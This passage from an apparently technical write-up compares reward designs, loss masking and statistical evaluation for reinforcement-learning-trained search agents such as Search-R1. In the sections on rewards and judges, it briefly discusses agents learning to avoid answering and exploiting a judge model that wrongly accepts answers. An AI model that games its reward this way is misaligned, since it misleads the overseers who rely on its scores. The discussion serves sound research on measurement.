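3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

4. The program adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in episodes with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text in episodes with a negative advantage less likely.

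Two limits keep the changes small. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the intended direction, moving it further in the same update does not improve the training objective further. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so the pointless third search in the Curious episode would get as much credit as the two useful ones.

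PPO, the default in Search-R1, instead trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction, so one episode per question is enough. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed late in training. Their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1% exact match on seven datasets with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO. In the other three comparisons, GRPO was about one point ahead. Xu and colleagues also found that GRPO was the least stable method, although its final score was slightly higher than PPO's.

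### Leaving the search results out of the loss

The transcript of an episode mixes the model's text with passages from the retriever. If training treated both alike, a high reward would also train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages it had just read. The usual solution is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps only the model's tokens in the training calculation. The mask must also apply to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

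Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask. Removing it lowered the average from 43.1% to 34.3%. HotpotQA fell from 43.3% to 32.5% and MuSiQue from 19.6% to 10.8%. A mistake in the mask can therefore lower scores more than most choices of reward do. Jayadas and colleagues build the mask from the role of each message (model or tool), which is safer than searching the text for tags. Printing the unmasked text of one episode before training is also a useful way to check that it contains no passages.

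### Six rewards for the same five episodes

These are the main rewards in use. A condition in square brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

```
Exact match      r = 1 if the answer matches a reference, otherwise 0

Token F1         r = F1

F1 with floor    r = F1    if F1 > 0
                     0.1   if F1 = 0 and the format is valid
                     0     otherwise

Thresholded F1   r = F1 if F1 ≥ 0.3, otherwise 0

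F1 with          r = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]
penalties

Judge            r = 1 if the judge accepts the answer, otherwise 0
```

The floor comes from ReSearch, and the penalties come from Xu and colleagues. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses thresholded F1 in training and reports exact match.

Here is an invented group of five attempts at the Curious question, whose reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". All five agents searched at least once.

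| Submitted answer | Exact match | Token F1 | F1 with floor | F1 with penalties | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Pike County, Mississippi | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Under exact match, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing about answering from this group, even though the first answer is right.

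Token F1 scores differ between the episodes, with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.34, so the advantages from top to bottom are +0.88, +0.88, +0.39, −1.07 and −1.07. But the third answer is wrong and has a positive advantage, which makes the model more likely to answer "Jackson, Mississippi" next time. A threshold of 0.3 wouldn't prevent this. With the judge's scores, the only right answer has an advantage of +1.79 and the other four have −0.45.

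Plain F1 gives the wrong answer and the missing one the same score, while the floor and the penalties both put a gap of 0.1 between them. Some papers use a much larger gap. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 to any episode with the wrong format. If the missing answer here counted as a wrong format, the advantage of "Kentwood, Louisiana" would rise from −1.07 to −0.24, so the group would mostly train the model to finish in the right format. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) multiplies F1 by a format score of 0 or 1, which leaves no gap between the two answers.

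### Three comparisons of exact match and token F1

Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO. They tested three of these rewards, with three random seeds for each. Song and colleagues had earlier compared rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Xu and colleagues did so on two sizes of Qwen2.5, which they trained with PPO on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The columns show the reward used in training.

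| Experiment (average score, %) | Exact match | Token F1 | Third reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 (floor) | Exact match, seven datasets |
| Song and colleagues, 7B | 39.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 (substring match) | Substring match, three datasets |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 (penalties) | Exact match, seven datasets |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 (penalties) | Exact match, seven datasets |

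In the 0.8B experiment, the exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, even though exact match was also the test score. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last all three times. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match as the reward to test but hadn't registered a prediction. Under the same assumption, the chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time would be 11%.

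They also chose each agent's best checkpoint using the same questions as the reported scores, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally. Exact match trailed plain F1 by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points with the three seeds, and only the last gap is clearly larger than this effect. The comparison stopped at 180 training steps, but with the one seed that ran to step 310, the exact-match agent recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% and overtook the agent with the floor, so exact match may just take longer to train.

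Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Their 7B agent trained on token F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when both were tested on token F1 (47.1% against 49.6%). When the F1-trained agent's score dropped sharply during training, it also answered a smaller share of questions, while its accuracy on those it answered hardly changed. They call this answer avoidance and argue that, because a missing answer scores zero just as a wrong one does, the model gradually learns not to answer, which is simpler. Adding the two penalties stopped this and raised the average by 3.8 points.

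That explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero to both wrong and missing answers. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more, since it gives partial credit. Answer avoidance isn't unique to F1 either, as an agent that Xu and colleagues trained on exact match also stopped answering after its compulsory reasoning got out of control. Nobody has shown what causes this behavior.

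At 7B, F1 with penalties beat exact match by 0.7 points. This lead is also too small to rely on, because two groups' attempts at the same Search-R1 recipe differed by 2.8 points.

### A judge's verdict as the reward

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the token F1 reward with the verdict of a cheap judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live web search with GRPO, using eight episodes per question and three runs per reward. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then graded the agents on ten benchmarks. Agents trained with the judge did clearly better than those trained with F1. In another test, the even cheaper GPT-5-Nano worked about as well as Flash-Lite.

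The two Gemini judges agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements and found the cheaper judge wrong in 15 and the stronger one wrong in 13. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easy, so a small judge can be accurate enough.

They also list cases where F1 went wrong, such as partial credit for wrong dates and a score of 0 for "Trojans" when the reference was "the Trojan side". Their F1 also gave 0 to "56,000" against "56000", which the standard normaliser would count as equal. It was apparently stricter than the usual F1, so part of the judge's advantage may come from fixable normalisation errors.

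Their final agent scored 71.1%, up from 61.4% for the one they started with, but this gain also reflects a different training algorithm, better training questions and a more forgiving test environment.

A weak judge can still hurt training when the grading is harder. In *Search-P1*, a language model grades the agent's plan, its steps and partly correct answers. Replacing the default evaluator with Qwen3-8B lowered the trained agent's average from 47.3% to 44.1%. The smaller model's outcome scores matched human scores 78.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the default.

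Training also gives the agent many chances to find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, the judge could grade about 164,000 episodes (320 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight episodes per question). The test judge came from the same model family and may make the same mistakes. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, but a builder should repeat this check on answers from the end of training, when any exploitation would be most visible.

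### What could explain the disagreement

The two 7B experiments had opposite results, so model size doesn't explain the disagreement. A more promising explanation is how often every attempt in a group scores zero. Early in training, the 0.8B model matched the reference in about 4.7% of episodes. If every attempt had that chance, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and provide no training signal. The true share is probably higher, because the matches are concentrated in easy questions.

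PPO doesn't compare episodes within a group, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. Xu and colleagues also used larger models and easier questions, which make exact matches more common. Their 7B model averaged 43.3% when trained with GRPO and exact match, so exact match can work with groups of five if the model succeeds often enough.

Jayadas and colleagues propose the same mechanism but didn't log how much rewards varied within each group. Exact match did produce the smallest updates with every seed, as expected if many groups had no effect. The mechanism explains Song and colleagues' result less well, because a 7B model should produce exact matches fairly often. They also gave −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for a bad format, and tested with substring match, which is more lenient toward longer answers.

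Instability could explain the rest. The agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained with plain F1 learned to finish their episodes, but one agent's test score collapsed between steps 130 and 190 before recovering. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and reported the best one, so a collapse like this would not show in their reported score. Xu and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so they had fewer good ones to choose from.

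Training one model with both PPO and GRPO, on both easy and hard questions, with each reward and several seeds, could settle much of this. Larger groups are also worth testing, because 20 attempts per question instead of five would cut the share of groups without a match from 79% to 38% in the calculation above. A builder can also drop questions that the model always or never answers correctly, as Wan and colleagues did after 256 attempts at each. None of these experiments compares a judge with exact match or penalised F1.

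Until then, token F1 with a 0.1 gap between wrong and missing answers is a sensible default for a small model or hard questions. The gap seems harmless when agents already answer. Jayadas and colleagues found that it changed the average by only 0.2 points, and Wan and colleagues saw almost no effect from a similar bonus. If an agent starts to avoid answering, the gap may prevent a collapse. Logging the answer rate and the share of groups with equal rewards would show early whether either problem is developing.

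### Why training curves are not comparable

A higher training reward doesn't mean more right answers if the rewards are calculated with different formulas. In the first steps of training, the three 0.8B agents all matched the reference in 4.5% to 4.8% of episodes, but their average rewards were 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with F1 and 0.113 with the floor.

Later in the longest run, the agent with the floor reached the highest reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training (20.5%). It had received the floor reward for wrong answers in the right format.

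Papers also scale their rewards differently. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) uses (0.3 × format + F1) / 1.3, where the format score is 1 if the format is valid. Suppose an agent averages 0.40 in F1 and formats 90% of its episodes correctly, with an F1 of 0 in the rest. Its average reward would be 0.40 under plain F1, 0.52 under this formula and 0.30 under the rule in *DeepResearcher*. A builder can compare training runs by logging exact match for every run, separately from the reward.

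### How much of the gain is answer style

Training on string matches also rewards an agent for finishing on time and writing answers in the dataset's style. These habits are useful, but the score gains they produce can be mistaken for better searching.

Learning to finish with a valid answer can account for much of the gain. In the longest run by Jayadas and colleagues, 72% of episodes had no valid answer at the start of training and 1% at the end with plain F1. If 4.7% of all early episodes matched the reference answer, about 17% of the 28% that had a valid answer were right. If the untrained model had finished every episode at that accuracy, its score would have been about 12 points higher, compared with the 17 points gained in training. This estimate is probably too high, because the model was more likely to finish easy questions.

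Shorter answers seem to explain less of the gain here. An agent that only learned to drop extra words would gain in exact match but not in substring match, which already ignores them. For the plain-F1 agents, exact match on the test questions rose by 21.3 points and substring match by 22.4. For those trained on exact match, the gains were 17.9 and 15.4, so trimming explains perhaps 2.5 points of their exact-match gain. Still, Xu and colleagues found that training on F1 produced answers about 18% longer than training on exact match did.

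A better prompt can also produce some of these gains without training. Jayadas and colleagues raised the untrained model's exact match 6.6-fold by replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one, then about another 1.7-fold by choosing the best of 12 variants. They used the improved prompt for their baseline of 9.2%. Comparing a trained agent with a poorly prompted untrained one would wrongly attribute the gains from prompting to training.

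Grading the agent with both exact match and a judge, before and after training, gives a direct estimate of how much of the exact-match gain comes from wording. If exact match rises by 20 points and the judge's score by 12, roughly eight points come from answers that were already right but worded differently. Forcing an answer on the last turn in both tests would separate out the effect of the agent learning to answer before its turns run out.

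### Rewarding the searches themselves

A reward based only on the final answer treats an agent that found half the evidence the same as one that found nothing, if both answer wrongly. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested whether credit for individual searches helps. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 14,000 generated questions that came with sub-questions and supporting passages. The baseline reward was token F1 on the final answer, and they compared three ways to measure a search's progress:

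- **Coverage** is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- **Coverage in order** counts a sub-question only once the agent has also found the evidence for the ones before it.
- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer.

One of their questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A single search found the monarch, Naratheinkha, and a passage about Narathu, a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not the fact that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is two-thirds, but coverage in order is one-third because the middle link is missing.

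They then applied each measure in two ways. The first adds a quarter of the total progress to the episode's reward, which spreads the credit across all of the agent's text. The second leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the advantage only for the query that made the progress, based on how it compares with the same step in the other episodes.

| Average token F1 on seven datasets (%) | Added to the episode's reward | Credited to the query |
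|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Coverage in order | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Answer match | 52.7 | 53.5 |

Training on the final answer alone gave 51.3%. The best version raised the average from 46.3% to 51.1% on the four multi-hop datasets, but only from 56.7% to 57.9% on the single-hop ones. Average exact match rose from 39.2% to 42.6%.

In the first of two controls that help explain the gain, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit among queries at the same step, so that a query could get credit for what another episode found. When credit was based on coverage, shuffling lowered the average from 54.3% to 52.2%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on crediting the right query. When it was based on answer match, the average with shuffling was 50.4%, below the baseline.

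The second control tested whether search credit mainly helps when all five answers in a group score the same. Applying it only to those groups gave 52.1%, while applying it only to groups with different scores gave 54.0%. In an early sample, 332 of 768 groups had equal answer scores, but adding in-order coverage to the reward gave the episodes different rewards in only 63 of them. Agents that get the same answer score have often made the same search progress too.

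Giving the agent credit for its queries seems to improve its searching more than its reading. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with hardly any more searches. But at the same level of coverage, the agent's answers were no better than the baseline's.

In Jayadas and colleagues' experiments, 0.8B agents trained with the same reward differed by three to five points between seeds. Huang and colleagues report only one score per condition, so a three-point gain could be partly luck, although all six of their versions beat the baseline. They also used the seven test datasets while developing the method.

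A builder can calculate coverage for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue from their marked passages, if those passages are in the corpus. Answer match requires only the reference answer and achieved almost three-quarters of the best version's gain, so it is the easier one to try first. It works poorly for yes/no questions, because almost any passage can contain the word "no".

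## Comparing two scores: sample size, repeated runs and unequal set-ups

An agent may score three points higher than another because its method is better, because its training run was lucky, or because it was tested with a different corpus, search budget or grader. On a small dataset, a gap of three points can also be due to chance alone.

### How precise one score is

The usual 95% interval for a share of right answers depends only on the score and the number of questions:

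```
interval  = score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / questions)

Bamboogle = 0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 125)
          = 0.44 ± 0.087
```

An agent that gets 55 of Bamboogle's 125 questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 53% on questions of this kind.

| Question set | Questions | Score (%) | 95% interval (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 44 | ±8.7 | 11 |
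| Subset of 200 | 200 | 44 | ±6.9 | 9 |
| Subset of 500 | 500 | 44 | ±4.4 | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 20 | ±1.6 | 2.5 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 43 | ±1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 38 | ±0.8 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how far apart two agents' true scores must be for a paired test (explained below) to detect the difference 80% of the time, assuming the agents disagree on a fifth of the questions.

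When two papers each draw their own subset of 200 questions, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Publishing the question identifiers lets the next team use the same subset.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B got none of the Bamboogle questions right when it reasoned step by step without search, so the formula would give an uncertainty of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples and extreme scores, gives a range of 0% to 3%.

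### Testing two agents on the same questions

When both agents answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ can show which is better. On Bamboogle, the best agent of Zou and colleagues beat its nearest rival by 74 right answers to 70. The split below is invented but fits those totals:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent right | 62 | 12 |
| Best agent wrong | 8 | 43 |

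The agents differ on 20 questions, which split 12 to 8. If the agents were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would turn up about half the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and here it gives no reason to prefer either agent.

A reader can sometimes apply the test without seeing the individual answers. The most favourable split for a lead of five questions is 5 to 0, which has a 6% probability if the agents are equal, so a lead of five or fewer can't pass the usual 5% threshold. A lead of six can pass, because a 6 to 0 split has a 3% probability. On Bamboogle, five questions are 4 percentage points.

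For larger datasets, an approximate interval is easier to calculate:

```
difference = (only A right − only B right) / questions

interval   = difference ± 1.96 × √(only A right + only B right) / questions
```

Suppose agent A beats agent B by 74 questions on HotpotQA, or 1.0 point. If they disagree on 700 questions, the interval is 1.0 ± 0.7 and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 2,000, it is 1.0 ± 1.2 and the lead could be chance. A reader who has only the two totals must treat the samples as independent, which gives about ±1.6. Publishing a right-or-wrong mark for every question takes little effort and can more than halve the uncertainty.

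### Repeated passes and training seeds

The single-score interval already includes the chance involved in which questions are in the dataset and which words the agent chose on that run. Greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, removes most of the chance in word choice. Jayadas and colleagues use it for all their tests. They note that the official code for Search-R1 and ReSearch also uses it but neither paper mentions it, so anyone who reproduces the results from the text alone might use random sampling instead.

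If the agent samples its words, repeated passes narrow the interval only to a limit. Suppose it answers half the Bamboogle questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 8% of the time, for an average of 44%. The interval is ±8.7 points for one pass and ±6.7 for the average of eight. Even with unlimited passes it would be ±6.3, because there are still only 125 questions. Treating the eight passes as 1,000 separate questions would give ±3.1, less than half the correct width.

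Training the same method again with a different seed would produce an agent with a different score, and testing on more questions or running more passes cannot account for this variation. A paired test can show that two trained agents differ, but the difference may come from the seed rather than the method. The 0.8-billion-parameter agents of Jayadas and colleagues differed by three to five points between seeds with the same reward. On a test of 51,713 questions, a paired test would almost certainly show a statistically significant difference between two such agents, even though they were trained with the same method.

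A comparison of methods should therefore treat each training run as one observation. Jayadas and colleagues used the same order of training data for all three rewards at a given seed, so the runs can be compared in pairs, which is more efficient. The three gaps between exact match and plain token F1 average 3.3 points, but with only three differences the 95% interval is ±7.7 points, which includes zero. If gaps kept varying this much, narrowing the interval to ±2 would take about 12 seeds per reward. At $120 to $140 per full run, the 24 runs for these two rewards would cost roughly $3,000. Repeating runs this many times is affordable for a small model but not for most large ones, so researchers working on large models should be more cautious about small gains.

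### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test questions

Reporting the checkpoint that scored highest on the test questions inflates the score by an amount that depends on the dataset. In the experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, each run had 18 checkpoints by step 180. If all 18 were equally good and any two disagreed on 16% of the questions, the highest score would be about 4.6 points too high on Bamboogle and 0.6 points too high on HotpotQA. Neighbouring checkpoints probably disagree less, which would make the bias smaller. Longer runs also have more checkpoints to choose from, so Jayadas and colleagues compare the rewards only up to step 180, which all nine runs reached.

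Their headline result has a similar problem, because the 35.2% average comes from the best run. No reward averaged more than 30.7% over its three seeds at step 180. Longer training may explain some of the gap, but a builder who runs the recipe once should still expect a result closer to the three-seed average than to 35.2%.

Jin and colleagues used the final checkpoint at step 500, or the last stable one if training had diverged, rather than choosing a checkpoint by its test score. A fixed rule like this is simpler than setting aside separate questions for choosing a checkpoint.

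### What an average over datasets hides

Most papers average scores across datasets without weighting by dataset size, so one Bamboogle question counts as much as about 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The choice of weights can change how large a gain appears, as with these two 7B Search-R1 agents. One started from Qwen2.5's base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the other from the instruct version, which has also learned to follow instructions.

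| Exact match (%) | Base | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 37.0 | +6.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 41.4 | −3.2 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6 | 14.6 | +5.0 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 36.8 | +6.4 |
| Average of the four datasets | 36.1 | 32.5 | +3.6 |
| Average over all questions | 37.9 | 37.1 | +0.9 |

Weighting the datasets by size isn't clearly better, because 2WikiMultiHopQA supplies 56% of the questions and many of its answers are "yes" or "no". But the unweighted average is much noisier than it needs to be. For the base agent, the average's interval is ±2.2 points, and Bamboogle accounts for 94% of the variance. Leaving Bamboogle out narrows the interval to ±0.7 points. A paper can report Bamboogle separately and average the other three datasets.

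Published averages are also worth recalculating. Xu and colleagues compare three training algorithms on a 7B model and report average scores of 43.7% for REINFORCE, 43.3% for GRPO and 42.2% for PPO. The first two figures match the midpoint between the single-hop and multi-hop averages. PPO's figure matches the plain average of all seven datasets, which is lower because four of the seven are multi-hop. With the plain average for all three, REINFORCE scores 42.5% and the other two score 42.2%. Its lead over PPO falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, so the 7B results hardly support the claim that REINFORCE is more accurate. It did use fewer searches, and at 3B it still leads PPO by 3.1 points.

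### Checking which scores are possible

A single pass over Bamboogle's 125 questions can produce only multiples of 1/125, or 0.008. A score of 0.432 means 54 right answers, but a score of 0.435 is impossible. This quick check can reveal that a paper scored a different number of questions than readers would assume.

Nearly all the Bamboogle scores that Jin and colleagues publish match a whole number of right answers out of 125. The exceptions are 0.293, 0.355 and 0.210. The last two match 44 and 26 right answers out of 124, so one question may have been left out, though they could also be typing errors.

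The Bamboogle scores in the prompt comparison by Xu and colleagues fitted multiples of 1/64 instead, and so do most of their others:

| Reported score | Nearest multiple of 1/125 | Nearest multiple of 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.453 | 0.456 | 29/64 = 0.453 |
| 0.422 | 0.424 | 27/64 = 0.422 |
| 0.406 | 0.408 | 26/64 = 0.406 |
| 0.375 | 0.376 | 24/64 = 0.375 |
| 0.125 | 0.128 | 8/64 = 0.125 |

Only about 6% of three-decimal scores fit a multiple of 1/64, so five fits are unlikely to be a coincidence. Xu and colleagues report 13 different exact-match scores on Bamboogle from their own runs, and 10 of them fit. Their appendix details the training and retrieval settings but doesn't give a question count, so we can only infer that most of their tests covered 64 questions.

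The appendix offers a possible cause. Training used small batches of 64 episodes. If the test program used the same batch size and discarded an incomplete final batch, it would have scored the first 64 Bamboogle questions and dropped the other 61. The same fault would drop only 45 of HotpotQA's 7,405 questions, too few to notice.

Three of the 13 scores don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 64. Two of them, 0.162 and 0.135, don't match one out of 125 either. The third is the 7B score of the final system, Search-R1++, which is 0.448, or exactly 56 out of 125. Its baseline scored 0.406, or 26 out of 64. If both inferences are right, the 4.2-point gain on Bamboogle compares scores on different sets of questions. With 64 questions, the baseline's score alone has an interval of ±12 points.

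The check works only for small samples. With 7,405 questions, the possible scores are so close together that every three-decimal figure fits.

### One method, several Search-R1 scores

Many papers use Search-R1 as a baseline, but "Search-R1" can refer to several agents. Jin and colleagues trained base and instruct models with both PPO and GRPO. These are the average exact-match scores on seven datasets, along with the figures that two later papers use:

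| Search-R1 average (%) | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, base | 30.3 | 43.1 |
| PPO, instruct | 32.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, base | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, instruct | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Baseline in *Search-P1* | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Reproduction by Xu and colleagues, PPO | 28.9 | 40.3 |

At 3B, the two later papers differ by 4.7 points, probably mostly because they used different model variants and training algorithms. *Search-P1* uses instruct models, and its figures match the GRPO instruct results of Jin and colleagues on every dataset. Xu and colleagues used PPO. They don't state whether they started from the base or the instruct model, but their 3B scores are much closer to the original base agent's. On MuSiQue, for example, they got 4.8%, compared with 4.9% for the original base agent and 10.3% for the instruct one. If they did use the base model, the difference in variant and algorithm explains 3.3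 of the 4.7 points, and the failure to reproduce the original score explains the other 1.4.

At 7B it is harder to guess which model the reproduction started from. Its score is 2.8 points below the original base agent's and 1.8 points above the instruct agent's. Xu and colleagues write that they couldn't fully match the published performance, which suggests they were aiming for the base agent's 43.1%. The reproduction falls short of that agent by 7.2 points on HotpotQA but not at all on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the HotpotQA gap, so the training run or some detail of the set-up must differ. For instance, Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps instead of 500.

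The gain reported for Search-R1++ depends on the baseline. At 3B, it scores 33.1%, which is 4.2 points above the paper's own reproduction but half a point below the best 3B agent of Jin and colleagues. At 7B, it gains 3.9 points over the reproduction but only 1.1 over the original. A reproduction under the same conditions is the fairer baseline, but readers should see the original figure too, because a weak reproduction can make a new method look like an improvement when it isn't.

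Copying a baseline's published scores avoids that problem, but the two papers may have graded answers differently. *Search-P1* reports substring match, yet its Search-R1 figures are identical to the exact-match scores of Jin and colleagues. If *Search-P1* copied those scores and graded its own agent by substring match, its 7.7-point gain at 7B combines any real improvement with the effect of more lenient grading, and the published averages can't separate the two. Grading the new agent's saved answers by exact match would show how much of the gain remains.

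Jayadas and colleagues also reproduced the 3B agent, but used their compressed index. Even a careful reproduction often changes something that can affect the score.

### Why Search-R1's headline gain keeps changing

Different versions of the Search-R1 paper give its 7B improvement as 26%, 41% and 24%. All three are relative gains, and the differences come mostly from the baseline:

```
over a single search       43.1 / 30.4 = 1.418   (reported as 41%)
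over rejection sampling    43.1 / 34.8 = 1.239   (reported as 24%)
```

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to train the same kind of agent. The model attempts each training question five times with search, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that ended in a correct answer. The 24% gain therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds to an agent that already has the search loop and some training. The 41% gain also includes the benefits of repeated search and of training in general.

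The 26% is harder to trace. It appears alongside results for a Llama model and a list of baselines without rejection sampling, so it probably comes from an earlier set of experiments. The nearest match in the later results is the PPO instruct agent's score of 38.5 against 30.4 for a single search, a relative gain of 26.6%, but that may be a coincidence.

The headline gains also use the better starting model at each size, which is the base model at 7B and the instruct model at 3B. The 3B instruct agent scores 32.5%, which is 20% above a single search, while the 3B base agent is only 12% above it. Choosing between variants by their test scores introduces the same bias as choosing between checkpoints that way.

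A relative gain can grow because the baseline got worse. With a 14B model, the best Search-R1 agent scores 47.9%, a relative gain of 70% over the 28.1% from a single search. The single-search score was higher at 7B, at 30.4%, so part of the increase in relative gain from 7B to 14B comes from the weaker baseline.

Percentage points are easier to interpret, as long as papers label them correctly. Xu and colleagues call their gains of 3.9 and 4.2 percentage points an "average relative improvement", but the relative gains are 10% and 15%.

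### What a report must state

For someone else to compare a score with their own, a report needs to include:

- the dataset version and split, the number of questions scored, and their identifiers if it used a subset
- the exact starting model, including base or instruct, and the training algorithm, data and number of steps
- the corpus, retriever, index type and passages per search, with the full prompt and every limit on turns, searches and tokens
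- the grading code, the treatment of aliases and missing answers, and the judge model and its prompt if there was one
- the decoding settings, the number of passes and training seeds, the score for each seed, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- a score for each dataset, with an interval, and the formula behind any average
- which baseline scores the team produced itself and which it copied, with the variant and grader behind each copied figure
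- a right-or-wrong mark for every question, so that others can run a paired test
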